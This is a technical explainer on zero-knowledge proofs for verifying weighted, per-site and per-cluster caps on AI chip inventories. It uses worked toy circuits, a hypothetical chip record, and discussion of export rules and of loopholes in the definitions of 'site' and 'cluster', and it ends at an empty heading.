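# Zero-knowledge proofs of weighted and per-facility compute limits across different AI chips

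## What a compute limit is and what a zero-knowledge proof can say about it

A compute limit is a ceiling on the AI computing hardware that a state or a company may own, keep in one place or connect together. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about secret data is true without showing them the data. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in 1985. A government could use one to show a rival that its AI chips stay under an agreed limit while keeping the list of chips secret.

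That list is called the chip record. Each entry gives the chip type, the number of chips, their site and their cluster, which is a group of chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. The declaring party owns the record, makes the declaration and produces the proof. The verifier, either a rival state or an international body, checks the proof.

### Why limit chips, and why hide them

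AI development needs data, algorithms and hardware, but only the hardware is a physical object that takes up space in a building and draws power. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that this makes chips easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. They add that chips tailored to AI far outperform other hardware, so a party that gives them up cannot easily replace them with ordinary computers.

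Several proposals therefore start from the hardware. The treaty sketched in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require states to declare their clusters, consolidate their chips and admit inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of computing resources among the claims a verification system might cover. Rules about how chips are used also depend on knowing where the chips are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that inspectors have already located the vast majority of AI chips, because running a finished model takes relatively few of them and a small unmonitored stock would be enough to break the rules.

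No international cap on AI chips is publicly known. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, the US Treasury Secretary said that the two countries' presidents want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

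A declaring party has both commercial and military reasons to keep its chip record secret. The record would show competitors how much capacity a company has, which suppliers it uses and roughly how large a model it could train next. An article on the national security site Lawfare makes the general point that competition limits what states and corporations will reveal. The record could also help an adversary choose what to attack. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes the same fear in talks with North Korea, where a full declaration of nuclear sites would also serve as a target list if the talks collapsed.

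The military worry is weaker for big data centers than for missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a large AI site uses so much power and gives off so much heat that satellites can often detect it. The secret worth protecting at the largest sites is therefore mostly the number and type of chips inside, which a thermal image does not show. A small military site, however, may not stand out at all.

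A limit also has to account for differences between chips. Suppose one new chip has the computing power of four old ones. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, a party with 10,000 new chips would have four times the computing power of a party with 10,000 old ones, and a party already at the cap could quadruple its power by replacing old chips with new ones. If an old chip counts as 1 and a new chip as 4, the same cap of 10,000 allows only 2,500 new chips, so a party at the cap can't gain computing power by switching. Each chip type's weight is called its rating, which can be expressed in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100.

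Arms control has precedents for both the weights and the use of several caps at once. New START, the US–Russian treaty signed in 2010, set separate limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in all. It counted warheads partly by assigning a fixed number to a delivery system, so each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. An agreement on chips would similarly cap the total, each site and each cluster.

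### Finite fields, hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The proofs work on whole numbers in a finite field, a set of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In the field of 97 elements, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 60 + 50 = 110, which wraps to 13. Division also works because 97 is prime. For example, 7 × 14 = 98, which wraps to 1, so dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 14. Many real proof systems use primes about 77 digits long.

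A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. A toy version for two numbers, in the field of 97 elements, is

$$h(x, y) = 10x + 7y$$

so that h(4, 61) = 40 + 427 = 467, which wraps around to 79. A real hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles its input far more thoroughly and returns 256 bits.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret number without revealing it. To commit to the number 4, the declaring party draws a random number, say 61, and publishes the hash of the two, 79. It can later open the commitment by revealing 4 and 61, which anyone can check by recomputing the hash. A good commitment is *hiding*: 79 reveals nothing about the 4, because every other value could also have produced 79 with some random number. It must also be *binding*, meaning that the party cannot later open it as a different number. The toy function is not binding. The pair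 9 and 40 also hashes to 79 (90 + 280 = 370, which wraps to 79), and anyone can find that pair with school algebra, so a cheat could commit to 4 and later reveal 9. Such pairs also exist for a 256-bit hash, but finding one by brute force takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a 39-digit number.

A Merkle tree combines the commitments for all the rows of a long record into one value, so the declaring party doesn't have to publish each one separately. With four commitments, 79, 20, 33 and 41, the declaring party hashes them in pairs, h(79, 20) = 57 and h(33, 41) = 35, then hashes the results to get the root, h(57, 35) = 39. The root is a commitment to the whole list. To show that 20 was on the list, the declaring party supplies its neighbor, 79, and the hash of the other pair, 35. The verifier recomputes 57 and then 39 without seeing 33 or 41. For a list of about a million entries, this check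 takes only 20 steps.

### Two hidden numbers that add up to at most 10

A cap applies to all the rows together, and opening a row reveals its contents, so the declaring party needs a way to prove facts about the rows without opening them. It first writes the fact as a circuit, which is a set of equations that use only addition and multiplication in the field. The values the verifier sees are the public inputs, and the hidden values that make the equations true are the witness. For the claim "I know a square root of 36", the circuit is the single equation w × w = 36, the public input is 36 and the witness is 6.

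Proving that a number is at most some limit takes more work, because a circuit has no built-in test for which of two numbers is larger. In the field of 97 elements, for example, 10 − 12 is −2, which is the same element as 95. The usual remedy is a range check, which shows that a number lies between zero and a stated bound. The party writes the number in binary, so 13 becomes 1101 (8 + 4 + 0 + 1). For each bit b, the circuit includes the equation b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Four bits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 15, so 13 passes the check and 95 fails.

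Suppose a declaring party has 4 chips at one site and 3 at another, and the cap is 10. It has already published a commitment to each number. The commitment to 4 is 79, as above, and the commitment to 3 is 73, computed with the random number 20. The circuit contains four groups of equations.

1. The hidden numbers and their random numbers hash to 79 and 73.
2. Each hidden number is a sum of four bits.
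3. The two numbers plus a third one, the unused allowance, equal 10. Here the allowance is 3.
4. The allowance is also a sum of four bits.

The public inputs are 79, 73 and 10. Everything else belongs to the witness.

Each group blocks a different way of cheating. A party with 8 and 4 chips would need an allowance of −2, which wraps around to 95, and the fourth group rules that out. If a party has 50 and 52 chips, the total of 102 wraps around to 5 and leaves an allowance of 5, which is within the permitted range, so only the range checks on the individual numbers catch it. Without the first group, a party with any number of chips could fill in two zeros, and its proof would show only that two small numbers exist.

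To let the verifier check these equations without seeing the values, the prover in many modern systems encodes the witness in polynomials and commits to them. The equations all hold exactly when a certain identity between polynomials holds, and the verifier tests that identity at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so with a million equations and a 77-digit prime, a false identity would have roughly a one in 10<sup>70</sup> chance of passing. With the toy field of 97 elements, the test would be nearly worthless. The prover also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the value at the test point reveals nothing about the witness.

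### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

In standard notation, the prover shows that for a public input *x* it has a witness *w* such that (*x*, *w*) satisfies an agreed relation *R*. In the example, *R* is the four groups of equations. Three properties make the method useful.

**Completeness** means that an honest prover with a valid witness can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. The party with 4 and 3 chips never fails the check by chance. This matters in a treaty because a failed proof could look like a violation.

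**Soundness** means that a dishonest prover cannot feasibly produce an accepted proof of a false statement. This is not quite enough for commitments. As the toy example showed, some random number opens 79 as almost anything, so the statement "there exist two numbers behind these commitments that add up to at most 10" is true even for a party that committed to 50 and 52. Proof systems therefore provide a stronger property, often called knowledge soundness, which means that the prover must actually have a witness to produce an accepted proof. Since a binding commitment leaves the prover with only one opening that it can find, the numbers in the proof have to be the ones it committed to. Inspectors still have to check whether those were the true numbers of chips.

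**Zero knowledge** means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the formal definition, which uses a hypothetical program called a simulator. The simulator gets only the public input, not the witness, and must produce a transcript that no efficient test can distinguish from a real exchange with the prover. If a simulator exists, the verifier could have generated everything it saw without the prover, so the exchange reveals nothing about the witness.

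The verifier still learns something from the statement and the public inputs. It knows that the two numbers total at most 10, and if the cap were zero, it would know both numbers exactly. It can also count the commitments, so a party that publishes one for each site reveals how many sites it has, even though the proof is zero-knowledge.

### A list of hardware and a training run

A zero-knowledge proof of facts about a list of chips takes far less computation than a proof of what those chips computed. Zero-knowledge proofs have a reputation in AI policy for being impractical, and *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, calls cryptographic methods of this kind "egregiously expensive" for AI, but that judgment is about the second kind of proof.

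Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large language model, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A chip record with a million rows, at a generous 10,000 equations per row, comes to 10<sup>10</sup> equations. Operations and equations are different units, but the gap of fifteen orders of magnitude is large enough for a loose comparison.

The arithmetic also differs. AI chips use floating-point numbers and round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, whereas field arithmetic is exact. Most earlier proof systems for AI therefore convert the model to another number format first and prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips ran. Chip counts are whole numbers, so they need no conversion.

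According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a language model produced a given output, and can prove single steps of fine-tuning. The prover does almost all of the work, because it must commit to billions of model weights and recompute every intermediate value in the finite field.

Zero-knowledge proofs cannot yet cover a full training run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design in which the developer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure beforehand, publishes hashes as the run proceeds, and proves only the steps that an auditor picks at random. The paper estimates that this would add about 2–10% to the developer's training budget, but nobody has built such a system. It also estimates that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, and it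 lists thirteen open problems, the riskiest being a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the step that computes how to adjust the weights) for a model with even a million parameters.

The two kinds of proof also establish different facts. An inventory proof would not reveal that a party within its chip limit was slowly training a forbidden model, and a proof about one declared training run gives no information about chips in another building. An agreement that caps hardware can do without the harder proof about training, but one that caps training needs some check, cryptographic or otherwise, on what the chips are doing.

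### What exists so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a design for zero-knowledge proofs over an inventory of AI chips, or to have deployed such proofs. The literature on verifying AI agreements comes close to the idea but does not develop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states a preference for having states report their large-scale computing through confidentiality-preserving technologies, but does not give a construction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of chip locations as an open problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls zero-knowledge proofs a "tentative plan B" for evaluating evidence of how chips are used, behind evaluation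 on isolated computers.

There are closer precedents in other fields. *Emission Impossible* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to claims about carbon emissions, where publishing the supporting data would expose a company's supply chain. The closest precedents are in arms control. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested using cryptographic commitments to declare conventional forces in Europe as early as 1990, and a 2005 National Academies report discussed doing the same for nuclear stockpiles.

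Philippe and colleagues turned that idea into a concrete scheme for North Korea. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and give every point a leaf in a Merkle tree, including the great majority that are empty. The state hands over the root at the start of talks and opens individual leaves as the talks progress, and an inspection follows each opening. If the other side suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and the state must show whether that leaf was empty. This gives the state a strong reason to declare everything at the outset. But the state can only open a leaf or keep it closed. The scheme cannot prove a total over the closed leaves, so it cannot show that a hidden stockpile is under a cap.

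*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that tracks warheads using zero-knowledge proofs, the nearest working design to a chip-limit proof. Every warhead has a digital passport. Each time someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, its owner sends the other side a commitment to the new passport entry and a proof that the change follows treaty rules, for example, that the location is on an agreed list and the journey took a plausible time. Perry and Zhukov built a prototype, and their team demonstrated a proof of concept to the US State Department in 2023. A proof takes about 33 minutes to produce on a rented server with 64 GB of memory. It is 384 bytes long and takes about 23 milliseconds to check.

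Those figures are good evidence that rivals could use ordinary computers to exchange proofs about secret military records. However, each proof covers only one warhead, showing that its latest entry is a lawful successor to the previous one. By default, the commitments hide even the number of warheads. A chip limit requires a proof about every row at once, with a rating for each chip type and separate sums for each site and cluster. Perry and Zhukov's circuits do not compute these sums.

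## Writing the total, site and cluster limits as exact statements

A circuit tests equations, so negotiators have to turn every limit into arithmetic before anyone can prove that a party obeys it. A limit such as "no data center may hold more than 90,000 H100-equivalents" is still too vague, because it doesn't specify whether two buildings on opposite sides of a road are one data center or two, or whether chips still in their boxes count. If the parties disagree on those points, even a flawless proof won't settle whether the limit was obeyed, because each side will think it proves something different.

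The formulas here are a construction from ordinary sums and inequalities, with the closest real limits set beside them.

### A party with four sites

Suppose a party owns 210,000 AI chips of six types: Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200, which are successive generations of data-center chip; Nvidia's H20, a slower model for the Chinese market; Google's TPU v5p; and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each type's rating is its peak speed relative to an H100's.

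| Site | Cluster | Chips | Rating | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 40,000 H100 | 1 | 40,000 |
| A | A2 | 20,000 B200 | 2.275 | 45,500 |
| B | B | 60,000 A100 | 0.315 | 18,900 |
| C | C | 50,000 TPU v5p | 0.464 | 23,200 |
| D | D | 30,000 Ascend 910C | 0.809 | 24,270 |
| D | D | 10,000 H20 | 0.150 | 1,500 |
| All | | 210,000 | | 153,370 |

Site A totals 85,500 H100-equivalents and site D totals 25,770. Sites B and C have one row each. Sites A and B both hold 60,000 chips, but A has about four and a half times the capacity of B.

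The party's agreement with a rival sets a total cap of 160,000 H100-equivalents, a site cap of 90,000 and a cluster cap of 50,000. It also sets a monitoring threshold of 25,000, above which a site must admit permanent monitors. All four figures are hypothetical.

Row *i* of the chip record has a type *t<sub>i</sub>*, a number of chips *n<sub>i</sub>*, a site *s<sub>i</sub>* and a cluster *c<sub>i</sub>*. If *r*(*t*) is the rating of type *t*, the row contributes *r*(*t<sub>i</sub>*) × *n<sub>i</sub>*. Circuits need whole numbers, so the parties multiply all ratings and caps by 1,000. The A100 then counts as 315 and the total cap becomes 160,000,000. This avoids rounding, which could put a site near its cap on the wrong side of it.

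### The total cap

The total cap is a single inequality over every row:

$$T = \sum_i r(t_i)\, n_i \le 160{,}000$$

The party's total is 153,370 H100-equivalents, so it complies with the limit of 160,000. The verifier learns from one proof that the total is between 0 and 160,000. It does not learn that 6,630 H100-equivalents are unused, or what kinds of chips make up the total.

A second proof about the same record, with a different cap, would give the verifier more information about the total. If the party also proved that its total was at most 155,000, and then declined to prove 150,000, the verifier could guess the total to within 5,000. Because a refusal is as informative as a proof, the verifier could find the exact total in at most 18 requests by halving the range each time. The agreement should therefore fix the caps in advance and give neither side a right to request proofs for other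 values. Lowering the cap can also reveal information about a party's total. If the new cap is 150,000 and one party asks for six months to comply, its total is probably between 150,000 and 160,000.

The nearest real example is the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited the AI chips that most countries could import. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the text, gives the ordinary allocation as 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is the export-control measure of a chip's performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country could have imported about 50,000 of them, or twice that if its government gave the United States certain assurances.

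The rule never worked as a cap. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The text is still a useful warning that a sum can omit chips a reader would expect it to include. BIS was to add up only the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025, although the rule described the allocation as an installed base, which suggests a count of the chips in a country. The sum therefore left out older chips. It also left out small orders, because a buyer could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license.

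Approved data center companies had their own allowance. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), once a company was approved, its new chips no longer counted against the host country's allocation. The company allowance began at 633,000,000 TPP per country in early 2025 and rose to 5,064,000,000 in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. One company could therefore have installed more than six times the country's own allocation. An agreement meant to limit a state's total capacity would have to specify whether the total covers every chip on the state's territory or every chip its companies own.

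It would also have to specify whether idle chips count. The Diffusion Rule stopped counting lost, broken and resold chips against company allowances, but its reporting duties covered chips that a company had received and not yet installed. For a total cap, counting stored chips is safer, because a party could otherwise keep extra chips in a warehouse and install them the day after the proof.

### The site cap and the monitoring threshold

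A site cap needs a separate sum for each site *s*, taken only over the rows that belong to it:

$$S_s = \sum_{i:\, s_i = s} r(t_i)\, n_i \le 90{,}000 \quad \text{for every site } s$$

The largest site is A, with 85,500, so all four comply.

One proof per site reveals the number of sites, just as one commitment per site would. This reveals little about this party's total, because four sites of at most 90,000 each could hold 360,000, which is above the total cap. A party with one site would reveal more, because the verifier could infer that its total was at most 90,000.

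An intelligence agency can also use the number of sites to check whether it has found them all. If it has found three sites and the party's proofs cover four, it knows that one is missing. Revealing the number matters less when the sites are large enough for satellites to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the threshold for reliable satellite detection of a data center at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. All four sites in the example are larger than that, so a rival has probably counted them already. A party with a dozen small military sites would want to hide the number, and could do so by proving the statement for a fixed number of slots, say 64, and leaving most of them empty.

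The monitoring threshold is a different kind of statement, because a site may lawfully exceed it. Let *m<sub>s</sub>* be 1 if site *s* has monitors and 0 if it does not. Then the limit is

$$S_s > 25{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; m_s = 1 \quad \text{for every site } s$$

In other words, every site above 25,000 is monitored. Sites A and D need monitors because they are above 25,000, while B and C do not.

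The duty to accept monitors reveals more than the proof does, because the verifier sends the monitors and so knows they are at A and D. If the party accepts monitors only where it must, the verifier can infer that A and D are each above 25,000 and that the total is therefore above 50,000. The formula also allows monitors at a small site, so the party could volunteer site B as well, and the verifier could no longer tell which of the three were above 25,000. But the monitors at B might then see what is inside, so this only makes sense if the party cares more about hiding the sizes of A and D than the contents of B. The verifier always learns that an unmonitored site holds at most 25,000.

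The US export rule of November 2026 contains a threshold of this type. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals only about 760 H100s and applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones together.

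The rule counts computing power by customer, so a large data center with no such customers stays outside it. To express the rule as a formula, the chip record would need another column listing the customers each chip serves. The formula would also have to specify whether to add up the computing power provided to all these customers or calculate a separate sum for each. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies" in the listed countries, which suggests one sum over all of them. Another law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), refers to "an entity", which suggests a sum for each customer. A data center that gave 7,000,000 TPP to each of two Chinese companies would be over the threshold on the first reading and under it on the second. Lawyers can leave this ambiguity unresolved until a case comes up, but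 whoever writes the circuit has to choose a reading in advance.

### The cluster cap

The cluster cap, which limits the computing power available for any one job, has the same form as the site cap:

$$K_c = \sum_{i:\, c_i = c} r(t_i)\, n_i \le 50{,}000 \quad \text{for every cluster } c$$

Equivalently, the largest *K<sub>c</sub>* is at most 50,000. The party's largest cluster is A2, at 45,500. Site A has 85,500 in total but still meets the cluster limit, because A1 and A2 are separate clusters.

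A proof of this statement can hide which cluster is the largest and how far below the cap it is. The verifier may still combine the proof with other information. For example, if it knows that site C has only one cluster, it can infer that C holds at most 50,000, a much tighter bound than the site cap.

Publishing the size of the largest cluster instead, with a proof that no other cluster exceeds it, would reveal far more than that one number. The ratings table is public, so the verifier can divide 45,500 by each chip's rating. If the cluster contains only one type of chip, just two types give a whole number: 45,500 H100s or 20,000 B200s. The second is more likely because it is a rounder number, and it is correct in this example. If the party published 47,775 the next quarter, the increase of 2,275 would suggest that it had added exactly 1,000 B200s. The party should at least round a published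 maximum up to a coarse step, such as the next 10,000, which in this example would just give the cap again.

#### Operations per second and the number format

The best-known legal definition of a large AI cluster comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered a set of machines in a single data center, connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. The order required owners to report the location and computing power of such clusters but did not forbid them, so in the terms used here it set a monitoring threshold.

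The order did not specify how many bits each number in those operations had. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Dividing gives

$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10^{20}}{0.99 \times 10^{15}} \approx 101{,}000$$

so the threshold was about 50,500 H100s on one reading and about 101,000 on the other. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the 8-bit figure, but developers have trained many large models mainly with 16-bit numbers, and a company just under the higher line could have made a respectable case for not reporting. If the example party joined A1 and A2 with a fast network, the resulting cluster of 85,500 H100-equivalents would be reportable at 8 bits and exempt at 16.

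An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 989.5 trillion at 16 bits, so a limit in operations per second must name the number format. A limit in TPP largely avoids this problem because TPP multiplies the speed by the bit length, which gives about 15,800 in both cases. H100-equivalents have the same advantage if the ratings come from TPP.

#### A limit at 16 chips

At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary H100 servers. The threshold determines which clusters fall under the agreement's controls and is meant to support its limits on training. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

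Those are limits on the amount of computation in a whole run, whereas a chip record only bounds the run's speed. At half of its peak 8-bit speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. So a hidden cluster just under that size could carry out a run that needs approval, but would need about two years to complete a prohibited one. A cluster at the example's cap of 50,000 could complete the prohibited run in under six hours. Caps of that size would restrain a race between large developers but do almost nothing to enforce a ban on training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

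Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, finding hidden sites is the first enforcement task to become intractable, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. A proof that every declared cluster is below 16 is no harder to construct than one for 50,000, but two servers in a basement are easy to leave out of the record.

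### Limits on shares

Some limits compare one part of a party's computing power with the whole. A rule that no site may hold more than 60% of the total, for instance, would keep a party from concentrating its chips. Division in a finite field does not produce fractions, so the circuit multiplies instead. For a maximum share of *a*/*b*, the statement is

$$b \times S_s \le a \times T \quad \text{for every site } s$$

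With a 60% limit, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. For Site A, the left side is 5 × 85,500 = 427,500 and the right side is 3 × 153,370 = 460,110, so the site passes. Its share is about 56%, so it would fail a 50% limit.

A site's share depends on the party's total as well as on the site's own chips. If the party closed site B, its total would fall to 134,470 and A's share would rise to nearly 64%, so the party would breach the 60% limit by getting rid of chips. It could also fix a breach by buying more chips for its other sites. A share limit is therefore a poor substitute for a cap, and any agreement that uses one should allow some time to rebalance after a closure.

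A limit on a site's share of the total can also reveal more than a cap does. If no site has more than a quarter of the total, there must be at least four sites. If the verifier has worked out from power lines and cooling equipment that site A has about 85,500 H100-equivalents, a proof that A has at most 60% of the total implies that the total is at least about 142,500. The total cap alone gives no lower bound, but combined with this one it leaves a range of only about 17,500.

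The Diffusion Rule set several limits of this form for approved companies from the United States and 18 partners. In AGORA's copy, such a company could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside these 19 places and at most 7% in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. For these limits, the party would add up its rows by country instead of by site. If the example party were such a company and site B were in a country outside the 19 places, B's share of 12.3% would break the 7% limit.

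Under newer licensing conditions, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, an exporter of certain chips to China or Macau had to show that the exports' combined TPP was at most half that of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. If *E* is the total TPP of the exports and *U* is that of the US shipments, the rule is 2*E* ≤ *U*. A chipmaker has both numbers in its sales records, so it could prove this alone. Neither of two rival states could prove alone that they comply with a rule such as "neither side may have more than twice the other's computing power", because each state's total is in its own secret records. They would need a joint computation or a common published cap.

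### What counts as a site

The formulas take each row's site as given, so whoever defines "site" decides how restrictive the site cap and the monitoring threshold are. A party can work out from any definition how to split its chips to stay under them.

The party can end monitoring at site D by moving a small number of chips. D holds 25,770 H100-equivalents, just above the monitoring threshold of 25,000. If the party moves 1,000 Ascend chips to site C, D falls to 24,961 and C rises to 24,009, so both are below the threshold. (Moving 952 chips would be enough.) The monitors then have to leave D, although the party still has the same chips and the same total.

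Moving chips to a distant site costs money and makes the cluster less useful, but a careless definition of "site" makes such a move unnecessary. If a site is a building, the party can put the 1,000 chips in a new hall next door and run a cable between the two. Splitting site A into four halls of 21,375 each would free all of it from monitoring. If a site is everything inside one fence, the party can build another fence. If it is everything on one grid connection, the party can pay for a second substation, which is expensive but affordable for a project of this size.

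The Diffusion Rule defined a data center as a facility or "facilities" housing a networked computer system with many racks. Several buildings can therefore count as one data center, but the definition includes no test for when they do.

Distance is harder to fake, since anyone with a satellite image can measure it. The definition still needs care, because every chip must belong to exactly one site or the sums will count some chips twice. Suppose that buildings within 5 km of each other form one site, and that three buildings stand in a line, 4 km apart. The second building is close enough to share a site with either of the others, but the first and third are 8 km apart. The usual fix is to make the relation transitive, so that a chain of close neighbors forms one site, however long it is. In a region crowded with data centers, this could merge a company's buildings over tens of kilometers,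 so the parties might prefer to list the boundaries of the largest sites on a map and keep the distance rule for new ones. The list would disclose locations, but this reveals little about sites that are visible from orbit.

No geographic definition stops a party from spreading its chips over sites that are far apart and all slightly below the threshold. A further limit can. The agreement could cap the combined capacity of all unmonitored sites:

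$$\sum_{s:\, m_s = 0} S_s \le 45{,}000$$

The limit of 45,000 is again hypothetical. Before the move, only B and C lack monitors, and they hold a total of 42,100. After it, D lacks them too and the total rises to 67,870, which is over the limit, so the party has to keep monitors at D or at another site. Under this limit, the party gains very little by splitting a site into smaller ones. The drawback is that the verifier also learns an upper bound on the total outside the monitored sites.

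Splitting a data center among a company's subsidiaries, each with its own small allowance, calls for a similar remedy. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders dealt with this by adding up everything that went to the same ultimate parent company.

### What counts as a cluster

The natural way to define a cluster is by its network links. Executive Order 14110 used the word "transitively", meaning that if machine 1 has a fast link to machine 2, and machine 2 has one to machine 3, all three are in the same cluster even if 1 and 3 aren't directly linked. In graph theory terms, the machines are points, the links above the agreed speed are lines, and the clusters are the connected components. This puts every machine in exactly one cluster, as the formula requires. If a chip's machine has no fast link to another machine, that machine is its own cluster.

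Under this definition, one fast link can put a party over the cluster cap. A1 has 40,000 H100-equivalents and A2 has 45,500, both below the cap of 50,000. If the party connects them at more than the agreed speed, they become one cluster of 85,500, which exceeds the cap even though the total and site sums stay the same.

A party can build the large cluster without declaring it by installing many links that are each slightly below the threshold. Fifty links of 90 gigabits per second carry 4,500 in total, yet none exceeds 100. The definition should therefore count the combined capacity between two groups of machines, which is harder for an inspector to establish than the speed of one cable. The party can also disconnect A1 from A2 on the day of the declaration and reconnect them afterwards. In some data centers, optical switches can rearrange the network without anyone touching a cable, so the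 definition has to include connections that the installed equipment could make, even if they are off.

The order left another gap by requiring that all the machines be in a single data center, so two data centers with a very fast link between them still counted as two clusters. The November 2026 rule closes this gap by adding a category of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The firm already advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule would aggregate them, and to consider separating out the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries.

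That definition may go too far in the other direction. Ordinary cloud companies routinely copy data and shift work between distant data centers over connections much slower than those inside a training cluster. If all four example sites counted as linked, they would form one unit of 153,370 H100-equivalents and break both the site and cluster caps, even if the party could not train one model across them efficiently. A bandwidth threshold fits the purpose of a cluster cap better, but it will need revision, perhaps within a few years, as developers get better at training over slow connections.

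Neither definition ensures that the record is accurate. If the party connects A1 and A2 without changing their labels, it can still produce a valid proof that its largest cluster has at most 50,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors therefore have to check the network as well as count the chips.

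## Rating different chips on one scale

Every formula for the caps depends on the rating *r*(*t*). A chip has several arithmetic speeds, a memory size, a memory speed and a network speed, and the parties have to reduce all of these to one number. Small differences in that number matter. The example party's B200s are rated 2.275 each. If they were rated 2.5, the party would be exactly at two of its caps, and at 2.7 it would exceed all three with the same chips.

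### Total Processing Performance

Peak arithmetic speed is the easiest property to agree on, because manufacturers publish it. The US export rules turn it into TPP with the formula

$$\text{TPP} = \max_b \,(v_b \times b)$$

where *v<sub>b</sub>* is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, on numbers *b* bits long. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as on most data sheets. If the chip multiplies numbers of different lengths, *b* is the longer one.

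For Nvidia's A100, the calculation can start from the hardware. The chip has 432 units for multiplying matrices. In each clock cycle, every unit performs 256 multiply-and-add steps on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second:

$$432 \times 256 \times 2 \times 1.41 \times 10^9 \approx 312 \times 10^{12}$$

Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the result is the same.

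The H100's data sheet lists a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second "with sparsity", which means the chip skips half of the multiplications when two of every four weights in a model are zero. Most models don't have zeros in that pattern, and the export rules count only the speed without this shortcut. That speed is half as high, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by the 8-bit length of each operation gives a rating of 15,832.

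Nvidia lists a speed of 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with sparsity, for a server with eight B200 chips. Dividing by eight gives 9,000 per chip, halving that to remove sparsity gives 4,500, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000. AMD's data sheet for the MI355X, a rival to the B200, lists a speed without sparsity of 5,033 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 40,300.

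A ratings table also has to define what counts as one chip. Each chip in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, notes that Nvidia's chief executive spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs when he meant 3 million packages. If the example party counted pieces of silicon but applied the rating for a package to each one, cluster A2 would appear to hold 91,000 H100-equivalents instead of 45,500.

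### The choice of number format

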